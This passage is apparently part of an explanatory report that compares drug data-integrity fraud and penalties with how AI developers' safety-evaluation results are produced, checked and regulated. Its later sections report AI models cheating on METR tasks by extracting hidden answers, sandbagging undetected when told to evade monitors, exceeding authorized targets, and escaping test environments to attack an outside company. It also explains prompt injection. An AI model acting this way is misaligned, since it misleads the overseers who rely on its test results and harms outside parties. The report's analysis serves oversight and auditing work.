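| Repeat studies | The same applicants | Synapse's customers in the United States |
| Import ban | The company, and patients if the drug is scarce | Ranbaxy's plants at Dewas and Paonta Sahib |
| AIP | The applicant, and companies that rely on its data | Ranbaxy's applications from Paonta Sahib |
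| Withdrawn or suspended approval | The license holder, and patients who must switch | About 700 forms and strengths tested at GVK |
| Debarment | The banned person | Robert Shulman of Bolar |
| Civil claims | The company's owners | $350 million from Ranbaxy |
| Criminal fines | The company's owners or the convicted person | $10 million from Bolar |
| Prison | The convicted person | 57 months for Anne Kirkman Campbell |

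When a regulator rejects data or suspends an approval, the company holding the application takes the loss, even if a contract research organization (CRO) falsified the data. The CRO may lose its customers and close, but it does not pay for the repeat studies unless its contracts require it to.

This gives applicants a reason to choose CROs carefully. It works only if they can tell an honest CRO from a dishonest one, which is hard when they see only their own studies.

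Whoever owns a company when it pays a fine bears the cost. Daiichi Sankyo bore the cost of Ranbaxy's settlement over crimes committed before it bought the company, though the damages it later won shifted some of that cost back to the sellers.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Deterrence is a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency. In the simplest version, a penalty F deters a company if

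p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company will have to pay and G is its gain from the fraud. F includes every cost of getting caught, such as lost sales as well as fines. Suppose a false study would bring a company $10 million. If the chance of paying is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. If the chance is 20%, it has to exceed $50 million.

Delay weakens a penalty because the company can use the money in the meantime. With an annual discount rate r and a delay of T years, the condition becomes

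p × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ > G

The table shows the penalty needed to cancel a $10 million gain at a discount rate of 10%, in millions of dollars.

| Chance of paying | Paid at once | Paid after two years | Paid after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 242 | 429 |
| 10% | 100 | 121 | 214 |
| 20% | 50 | 61 | 107 |
| 50% | 20 | 24 | 43 |

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty about eight years after Dinesh Thakur's tip. A delay that long more than doubles the penalty a regulator needs to deter fraud. A regulator that raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 20% and cut the delay from eight years to two could deter the same fraud with less than a third of the penalty.

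A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a small contract research organization worth $30 million could gain $10 million by falsifying studies, no fine would deter it unless the chance of paying were above one in three, even if the fine came without delay.

Individual employees can also have different incentives from the company. A manager may collect a bonus this year and leave before the company pays any penalty. An analyst whose job depends on producing passing results, as at Able Laboratories, may lose it immediately if she reports a failure but has only a small chance of being punished for fraud, so a larger fine on the company would hardly affect her choice. Prison and debarment can punish such people directly, but only if authorities identify and convict them.

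### How long the frauds went undetected

The chance of detection is unknown because nobody can count the frauds that regulators missed. The cases already described at least show how fraud came to light. In the table, the time undetected runs from the earliest dated misconduct to the first discovery by a regulator or another outsider.

| Case | Route of discovery | Time undetected | Main penalty |
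|---|---|---|---|
| American Therapeutics' bribes | Competitor | About a year | $1 million fine |
| Bolar's copy of Dyazide | Federal inquiry that followed a competitor's complaint | Over a year | $10 million fine, loss of generic approvals |
| Able Laboratories | Insider | Unknown | Loss of approvals, bankruptcy |
| Ranbaxy | Insider | Up to five years | $500 million, import bans, AIP |
| Cetero | Insider | Up to six years | Repeat studies or retests by applicants |
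| Zolgensma | Insider | Unknown | None |
| Campbell's clinic in the Ketek study | CRO employee and inspection | Under two years | 57 months in prison |
| GVK | Inspection | Nearly six years | EU suspensions |
| Semler | Inspection | Unknown | EMA recommendation to suspend |
| Panexcell | Inspection | Unknown | EU suspensions, FDA rejection of all studies |
| Synapse | Inspection | Up to seven years | EU suspensions |
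| Synchron | Inspection and data analysis | Unknown | FDA rejection of all studies |
| Raptim | Data analysis | Up to five years | FDA rejection of in vitro studies |

The estimate for Raptim comes from Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds 'Significant' Data Integrity Breaches In CRO Raptim Studies*, which dates the studies to 2019–2023 and reports that the FDA raised possible falsification with the firm in 2024.

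Insiders exposed frauds at Able and Ranbaxy that earlier inspections had missed, while inspectors discovered most of the CRO frauds.

These periods probably understate how long fraud can last, since the table includes only frauds that were discovered. The Synchron case showed that penalties did not always follow quickly after discovery.

### Fines compared with gains

In January 1990 John Hargrove, a federal judge in Baltimore, fined Par $150,000 and its subsidiary Quad $250,000 for bribing FDA reviewers. Two small court charges brought the total to $400,400. Prosecutors had asked for $500,000. The fines were the first on companies in the generic drug scandal, according to Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*. Hargrove wanted to assure other generic companies that Par and Quad would "receive no advantage" from their crimes.

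Each company's fine equaled the one its former executive had already received. Dilip Shah of Quad had paid FDA reviewers $32,000, and Ashok Patel of Par had paid them $3,500. The corporate fines were about 11 times the bribes. But the companies gained faster approval, and without a figure for its value, it is impossible to tell whether the fines cancelled that gain.

Bolar paid a $10 million fine, about 15% of the $65 million or more in sales from its copy of Dyazide over 15 months. The fine was a larger share of its profit from the drug. Bolar also had to give up all its approved generic applications, which may well have cost it more than the fine.

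Ranbaxy could afford its $500 million settlement, which was less than it earned from six months of generic atorvastatin sales, but those sales were not proceeds of its crimes. Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the crimes had gained the company $100 million. The settlement was five times that amount, so if the penalty had been immediate, its expected cost would have exceeded the gain as long as the chance of paying was above 20%. However, the adulterated drugs dated from 2005 and 2006, and the company pleaded guilty in 2013. At a discount rate of 10%, a seven-year delay raises the threshold to about 39%. Including the cost of the import bans would lower it.

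Prison sentences were uneven. Judges suspended the prison terms of Shah and Patel. Steven Colton, a former Vitarine vice president, was sentenced to 27 months for false statements about six generic drug applications, according to Pink Sheet.

### Who the FDA has debarred

In February 2026, FDA's list of debarments related to drug applications contained 150 people, 142 of them banned permanently, and no companies. FDA's list of debarments that have expired or ended early has 62 entries, none of them companies. Two people are on both lists, so the agency has debarred about 210 people since 1993.

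Neither list shows any use of the power to ban companies, one of the main new powers in the 1992 Act. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary is on neither list, despite its seven felony convictions. In 2008, the minority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already identified convicted generic companies that the FDA could have debarred.

The FDA's current debarment list still includes many people from the 1989 scandal, such as the reviewers Charles Chang, Jan Sturm and Walter Kletch and the executives Raju Vegesna and Robert Shulman. Of the 150 debarments, 28 date from 1993 and 1994. Among later debarments, Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025) mentions cases of falsified laboratory results and physical examinations that never took place, as well as imports of unapproved drugs and a conspiracy to sell counterfeit cough syrup. The total therefore overstates how many people the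 FDA has banned for falsifying data.

The FDA issues few new debarments compared with its other actions. FDA Law Blog's *Drug Debarment Actions* (2017) reports that in fiscal 2016 the agency issued one debarment of this kind, while its drug center sent 151 warning letters. The FDA's log of changes shows 11 additions in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first four and a half months of 2026.

Debarments can also be slow. The committee's staff found that for debarments since 2000, the FDA took more than 38 months on average after a conviction to start the process. The Federal Communications Commission, which has a similar power, took about eight months to complete one. In some cases the FDA missed its five-year deadline and had to cancel the proceedings. It did not move to debar Campbell until almost three years after she went to prison. Until the FDA acts, a convicted person can legally go on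 working for drug companies.

The staff also used enforcement reports for fiscal 2003 to 2005 to list 40 convicted people whom they thought the FDA should have debarred. FDA employees told them the agency debars everyone who meets the legal criteria. The list reflects the staff's own reading of the law, but the missed deadlines suggest the agency did neglect some cases.

### What firms and doctors do after an inspection

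*An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) tracks what happened to clinical investigators after the FDA gave them its worst classification, Official Action Indicated (OAI). Between October 2010 and September 2015, the agency's drug center sent 2,248 letters after clinical trial inspections, and 104 of them were OAI letters. For-cause inspections led to 80 of the 104. None of the OAI letters went to a contract research organization (CRO), although 75 of the inspections covered CROs.

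Of the 90 investigators the researchers could follow, 63 had stopped running drug trials. The FDA had disqualified only eight of them. Another 17 had retired or resigned, and most of the others had not explained their plans. When inspectors returned to the 27 who continued, they found no problems at 16 sites and lesser violations at 11, and nobody received a second Official Action Indicated (OAI) letter.

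The study had no comparison group, and the researchers note that many investigators leave the field anyway, so the results are less encouraging than they look. Only 12 of the 224 violations in the letters were falsification, so the results mostly describe doctors who kept poor records or departed from the study plan. Such doctors may respond to a warning differently from people who invent data.

*Decay, Shock, and Renewal* finds that adherence to quality routines at drug factories tends to decay over time and that FDA inspections halt the decay. A study led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy similarly found that compliance fell as the time since the last inspection grew, RAPS reports. The pandemic lengthened the gaps between inspections. At the end of 2022, foreign drug inspections were still 79% below their earlier level, according to *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*,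 from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. Total drug inspections have since recovered considerably, to 1,248 in fiscal 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor.

These findings are good evidence that inspections affect ordinary quality work, but weaker evidence about fraud, because a company that falsifies records may respond to an inspection by hiding the falsification better.

Inspection results in India are similarly ambiguous. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026) reports that the share of Indian plants with an OAI classification fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, even though inspections became more frequent and less predictable. Fear of inspections could explain the fall, but so could the closure of the worst plants, investment in quality, or more skillful concealment.

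### Rewards for whistleblowers

Since insiders exposed several of the largest frauds, paying them to come forward might raise the chance of detection. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the effects of appeals court decisions that increased the potential rewards under the False Claims Act, the law Thakur used. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the additional suits were not mostly worthless.

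Rewards for whistleblowers may deter fraud as well as expose it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied successful whistleblower cases about overcharging Medicare. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred enough overbilling to save the program nearly $19 billion. All whistleblower payments since 1986 came to $4.29 billion, according to *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), a post about the study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

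Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits by building comparisons from other billing data, sometimes from different periods. The blogger objects that this gives the researcher one more choice that can affect the answer, but does not doubt the overall conclusion.

The result may not apply as well to drug data. Medicare has a record of every bill, so researchers can see whether a suspicious kind of claim declines after a lawsuit, but no comparable record exists of false bioequivalence studies. A whistleblower also has to connect the false data to public spending, as Thakur did, and an analyst at a foreign CRO may not know that American law offers a reward.

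### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) calls the chance of getting caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment, but its summary draws on Nagin's work and so is not independent support.

The simple formula does not predict this difference, because doubling either the probability of a penalty (p) or its size (F) has the same effect on the expected penalty. The difference must come from how people think about risk, or from the delay and limited assets that make large penalties less effective in practice.

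Research on companies suggests the same conclusion. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low. It found that new laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory measures such as inspections had a modest but consistent effect on individuals and mixed effects on companies. The evidence on punitive sanctions was too mixed to support a conclusion.

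Some of the same researchers then combined results from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). Regulatory policy was the only single measure that had a significant effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a commentary on the analysis, describes more frequent inspections as particularly important.

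The withdrawals of drug applications after China's 2015 order fit this pattern, since some companies withdrew only when an inspection was imminent. But the companies also faced a three-year ban, so it is unclear how much they were responding to the likelihood of being caught and how much to the severity of the penalty.

### Does fraud move to new firms?

Helmut Schütz, who hosts an online forum for bioequivalence specialists, argued that fraud will continue as long as the profit from using cheap CROs outweighs the risk. He was replying to Ohlbe (2025) in *Ooops ! They did it again*, a thread about the Raptim case. In his account, the applicant repeats the study elsewhere and the guilty CRO goes out of business, but its employees then take jobs at another CRO, where they know which mistakes to avoid.

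The repeated discovery of copied or overlapping blood curves, at Panexcell, Synchron and Synapse, is consistent with people carrying the method from one laboratory to another. It does not establish that they did, because different people could invent such an obvious trick separately. Schütz did not name anyone who had moved. His argument is strongest as a criticism of penalties that apply only to firms. China's criminal law can apply to individual CRO employees, and debarment can exclude a convicted analyst from work for American drug applicants.

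The opposing argument is that counting detected cases does not measure how much fraud sanctions prevented. If a manager decides against falsifying a study after reading about Ranbaxy, nobody records it. Cases can also rise while fraud falls sharply. Suppose CROs falsify 100 studies a year and regulators catch 5% of them, or five. New checks then raise the detection rate to 40%, and fear of them reduces falsified studies to 20 a year. Regulators would now catch eight, so cases would rise by 60% while fraud fell by 80%.

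None of the studies described here separates deterrence from better detection of false drug data, so the evidence is compatible with both arguments. The return of the same methods of falsification shows only that sanctions have not deterred everyone. Regulators could learn more by inspecting a random sample of drug studies in the same way every year, since the results would not depend on suspicion or risk scores. The FDA planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced foreign inspections, according to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, but that would test inspection methods, not the effect of penalties.

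### Shortages limit how severe a penalty can be

A regulator may be unable to carry out its harshest threats if patients need the drug. Ranbaxy's ganciclovir and some of the medicines Synapse had tested qualified for exceptions for this reason. A company that knows its drug is hard to replace can expect milder treatment, which weakens deterrence for the products patients depend on most.

The GAO reported that plants often develop shortages soon after an OAI classification. Strict enforcement may cause these shortages, but badly run plants are also more likely both to break down and to fail inspections. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* uses instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of a decision from the conditions that led to it. It reports that OAI classifications reduced the risk of later shortages, perhaps because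 they made plants fix their problems.

This is a good reason not to avoid OAI classifications for fear of shortages. It gives less reason to think that closing a plant or banning its imports wouldn't cause them, because a plant classified OAI often keeps running while it makes corrections.

Penalties on individuals avoid much of this conflict. Patients lose nothing when a court fines an executive or the FDA bans a dishonest analyst, as long as someone else can do the work.

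### India's registration of CROs

India has tried to make CROs answer for their own work. Since April 1, 2025, CROs have had to be registered with the national drug regulator to run trials or bioequivalence studies of new drugs in people. Before that, private contracts with sponsors largely determined a CRO's responsibilities, according to the International Bar Association's *India's clinical trials landscape*. Pink Sheet's *Combating Bioequivalence Data Fraud* reports that India made the change partly because a fault at a single CRO can affect many applications.

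*Regulation of Clinical Research Organisations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, describes the rules for these organisations (CROs). Registration costs 500,000 rupees and lasts five years. Inspectors can enter a CRO without its consent, search it and seize records. After giving the CRO notice and a chance to respond, the regulator can issue a warning, reject its results, suspend or cancel its registration, or ban it from running studies. The CRO can appeal to the government within 60 days.

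These penalties fall on the organization that did the work, which corrects part of the mismatch in the GVK and Synapse cases. But the regulator carried over the registrations of bioequivalence centers registered under older rules, so the change did not require them to pass a new check. The listed sanctions also apply to the CRO and not to its employees. An application must include the résumés of key staff, and a CRO must report a change of ownership within 30 days. The regulator could use this information to notice when managers of a banned laboratory move to another one.

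The required retention period for records may be too short for inspectors to detect some frauds. A CRO must keep its documents for five years after a study ends or two years after the tested batch expires, whichever is later. Spanish inspectors found overlapping curves in Synapse studies that were up to seven years old.

It is too early to judge the effect of the CRO registration rules. Parexel became one of the first CROs to complete its registration in June 2025, according to BioSpectrum India's *CRO Reforms*. The Raptim studies that the FDA rejected in March 2025 were all from before the rules took effect.

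## What records stand behind an AI developer's safety claims

AI developers also test their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, make large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out computer tasks. When such a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how safe it is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, the company ran most of the tests itself.

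A system card gives results, much as a drug application gives ratios and averages. The evidence behind them is the evaluation record, which consists of the model version, the prompts (instructions to the model), the settings, the full outputs, the grading and every run. Readers who have only the system card can't check its figures against this record, so they must trust the developer.

### How a safety figure is made

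Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could help a skilled team develop new biological weapons. One test used a harmless substitute task. The model received RNA sequences with a score for each, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones meant to score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic's partner on the test, had given the same task to 57 people since 2018.

| Step | What Anthropic did | How the choice can affect the figure |
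|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tested several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score | The released version may score lower |
| Test set | Used unpublished sequences | A model may have seen a published test during training |
| Prompts and tools | Gave brief instructions, a graphics processor and two hours of tool use | More time or better tools can raise the score |
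| Number of runs | Made eight attempts | A single attempt may be lucky or unlucky |
| Grader | Sent the results to Dyno, which used the same rules as for people | A lenient grader raises the score |
| Exclusions | Left runs below the median human score off a chart | The results can look more consistent than they were |
| Summary | Compared the model's average with the 75th percentile of the people | The best or worst run may give a different answer |

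Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile. Anthropic also reported two new measures that it said better distinguished recent models, but it still used the old ones to decide whether the model had passed the benchmark. Keeping the old measures matters because a developer that changes its measure after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer it wants.

Reporting the highest score is cautious when a test measures a dangerous ability, because a higher score indicates more risk. On one virology task, Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was 0.80 and Opus 5 scored 0.802, so a slightly lower score would have fallen below the benchmark. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, reporting the highest score would make the developer's model look safer.

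Anthropic's main conclusion was that Opus 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but the scores did not settle this. Opus 5 had scored about as well as, or slightly better than, Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. The difference is large, but three runs, two of them with an unfinished model, are weak evidence for an important judgment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale.

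### What a percentage leaves out

OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. How reassuring the zero is depends on the number of runs. If a model has no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

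1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 6% for 50 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Averages can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model act against its user. OpenAI reported that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries would fall from about 98% to 19%, which is a big improvement but still a much higher risk than 99.79% suggests. For some other attacks, OpenAI does report how often the model resists every attempt in a series.

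### Who keeps the records and who sees them

Anthropic evidently keeps many full transcripts of its tests. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it drew a random sample of 1,000 from its tests of that model's dangerous abilities and checked them for signs that the model had refused or deliberately underperformed. Another Anthropic model graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. This check is useful, but it was done by the company and its own model. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence its own measurement that way, as Peter Wildeford noted in a comment quoted by thezvi.

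Outside evaluators get more access than the public but less than the developer. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a test setup guide, answers to a questionnaire, some benchmark scores and information about internal incidents. METR did not list the full records of OpenAI's own tests among the material it received.

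METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

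A complete record may still mislead if the model behaves differently during a test. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. The transcript of such a test would be accurate, but the score would understate the model's ability.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR gave Sol over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. METR uses the estimate to help judge whether a model could automate AI research.

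Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
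| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those eight attempts, and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

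Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for exploiting faults in the test. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR published all three results, explained the rules and called none of the numbers robust, so none of this is fraud. But a developer that published only one of the results, without the rule behind it, could mislead readers without inventing any data. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on scores from OpenAI, so its outside judgment depended in part on the developer's own data.

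### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. It measures general ability, not safety, but it shows how much the test software can affect results. This software, called a harness, shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning settings.

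| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were therefore 62.7% and 99.9%. Switching harnesses affected the scores more than any change in the reasoning setting. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

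Again, neither result is fraudulent, and ARC Prize labeled both. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with its maker's tools, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

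The choice of harness could determine whether a model appears safe in a test of dangerous abilities. A developer could truthfully report a low score from a basic harness even though customers will use the model with better software. The result with the best available tools is more relevant for judging safety.

### Corrections and misconfigured tests

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how models handle health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. OpenAI also warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because graders, test sets and policies change.

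A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected charts that had the wrong model's name on them. In ALCOA terms, these were failures of attribution and accuracy. They look like ordinary mistakes, and the dated change logs show what the company changed.

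In 2026 developers disclosed more serious cases, in which misconfigured tests had let models escape supposedly isolated environments and reach outside systems. These were failures of test conditions rather than false reports of results, and stored records later helped investigators reconstruct the events.

### No official finding of falsified safety data

News coverage from September to mid-November 2026 reported lawsuits over AI developers' safety claims, but no official finding that a developer had falsified safety data. False figures could still have gone unnoticed, because few people outside the companies can compare the published figures with the evaluation records.

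California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The main accusation of deception concerns these assurances, not invented test scores.

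The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court had tested the allegations.

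Advocacy groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law, and its claims are allegations too.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

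California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and results. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They do not need the state's approval to release a model. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not require companies to keep the evaluation records behind the summaries (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

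The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The ban may therefore not cover a false figure about a lesser danger. It also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it makes the rule narrower than the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, which can apply when carelessness alone makes data unreliable.

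Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales. If the company had a 50% chance of paying the maximum for one violation, the expected fine would be $500,000, which would outweigh the gain from a false statement only if the gain were smaller. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Earlier California proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but SB 53 does not.

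SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a breach of these protections can recover legal fees, but the law offers no share of any penalty, unlike the False Claims Act, under which Dinesh Thakur received a reward. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, although a contractor who runs tests might be the first to notice a false result.

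### New York, the European Union and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, Mondaq reported. It lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include false statements.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of its AI Act, in application since August 2, 2026, lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an official request, whether intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine a provider that refuses it access to a model for an evaluation.

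In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

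## Applying drug data-integrity methods to AI safety evaluations

The FDA can compare a drug company's figures with its source records and act against the company if the two don't match. Nobody has equivalent powers over most AI developers' safety claims. Since 2023, researchers and officials have debated whether AI needs its own version of the FDA, but they have mostly focused on whether a regulator should approve models before release and paid less attention to how anyone would check that the test results are true.

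### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). In the British discussion paper *Safe before sale* (December 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute looked to the FDA for lessons on overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

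The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more doubtful. After consulting experts on drugs and AI, it concluded in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* (2024) that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, because testers can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. It expected potentially intractable problems with foundation models. But it argued that record-keeping rules like the FDA's would be a major improvement by themselves, partly because they would give enforcers evidence to use later.

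Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examined why approval works for drugs. The product is a specific molecule, regulators know who is testing it, and doctors have measured harms such as liver damage for decades. An AI model is harder to define because developers and customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not consider these obstacles permanent. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 but did not review them before sale until the 1930s. *Certified Safe* (2024) also listed much work to be done first, but urged governments to seriously consider approval.

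On May 6, 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said companies should release AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, saying he disliked parts of the order (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

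The executive order Trump signed on June 2 created a voluntary 30-day testing window before release. It also said the relevant section did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) said this ruled out an FDA for AI, though Congress could still create one by law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposes the idea because officials could use an approval power to punish companies they dislike.

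*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a data integrity program. Independent auditors would get secure access to a developer's private information and check its safety claims. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the researchers want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

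### The records an auditor would need

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. The test has 200 tasks, and the model attempts each one five times, making 1,000 runs. The developer has promised to add stronger safeguards before release if the model succeeds in at least 20% of runs. The honest count is 207 successes, or 20.7%, so anyone who wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to lower the figure slightly.

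The ALCOA+ attributes translate into the following evaluation record.

| Attribute | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The name of the person who started each run, and the exact versions of the model, test software and grader |
| Legible | A readable transcript, including every command the model gave to other software |
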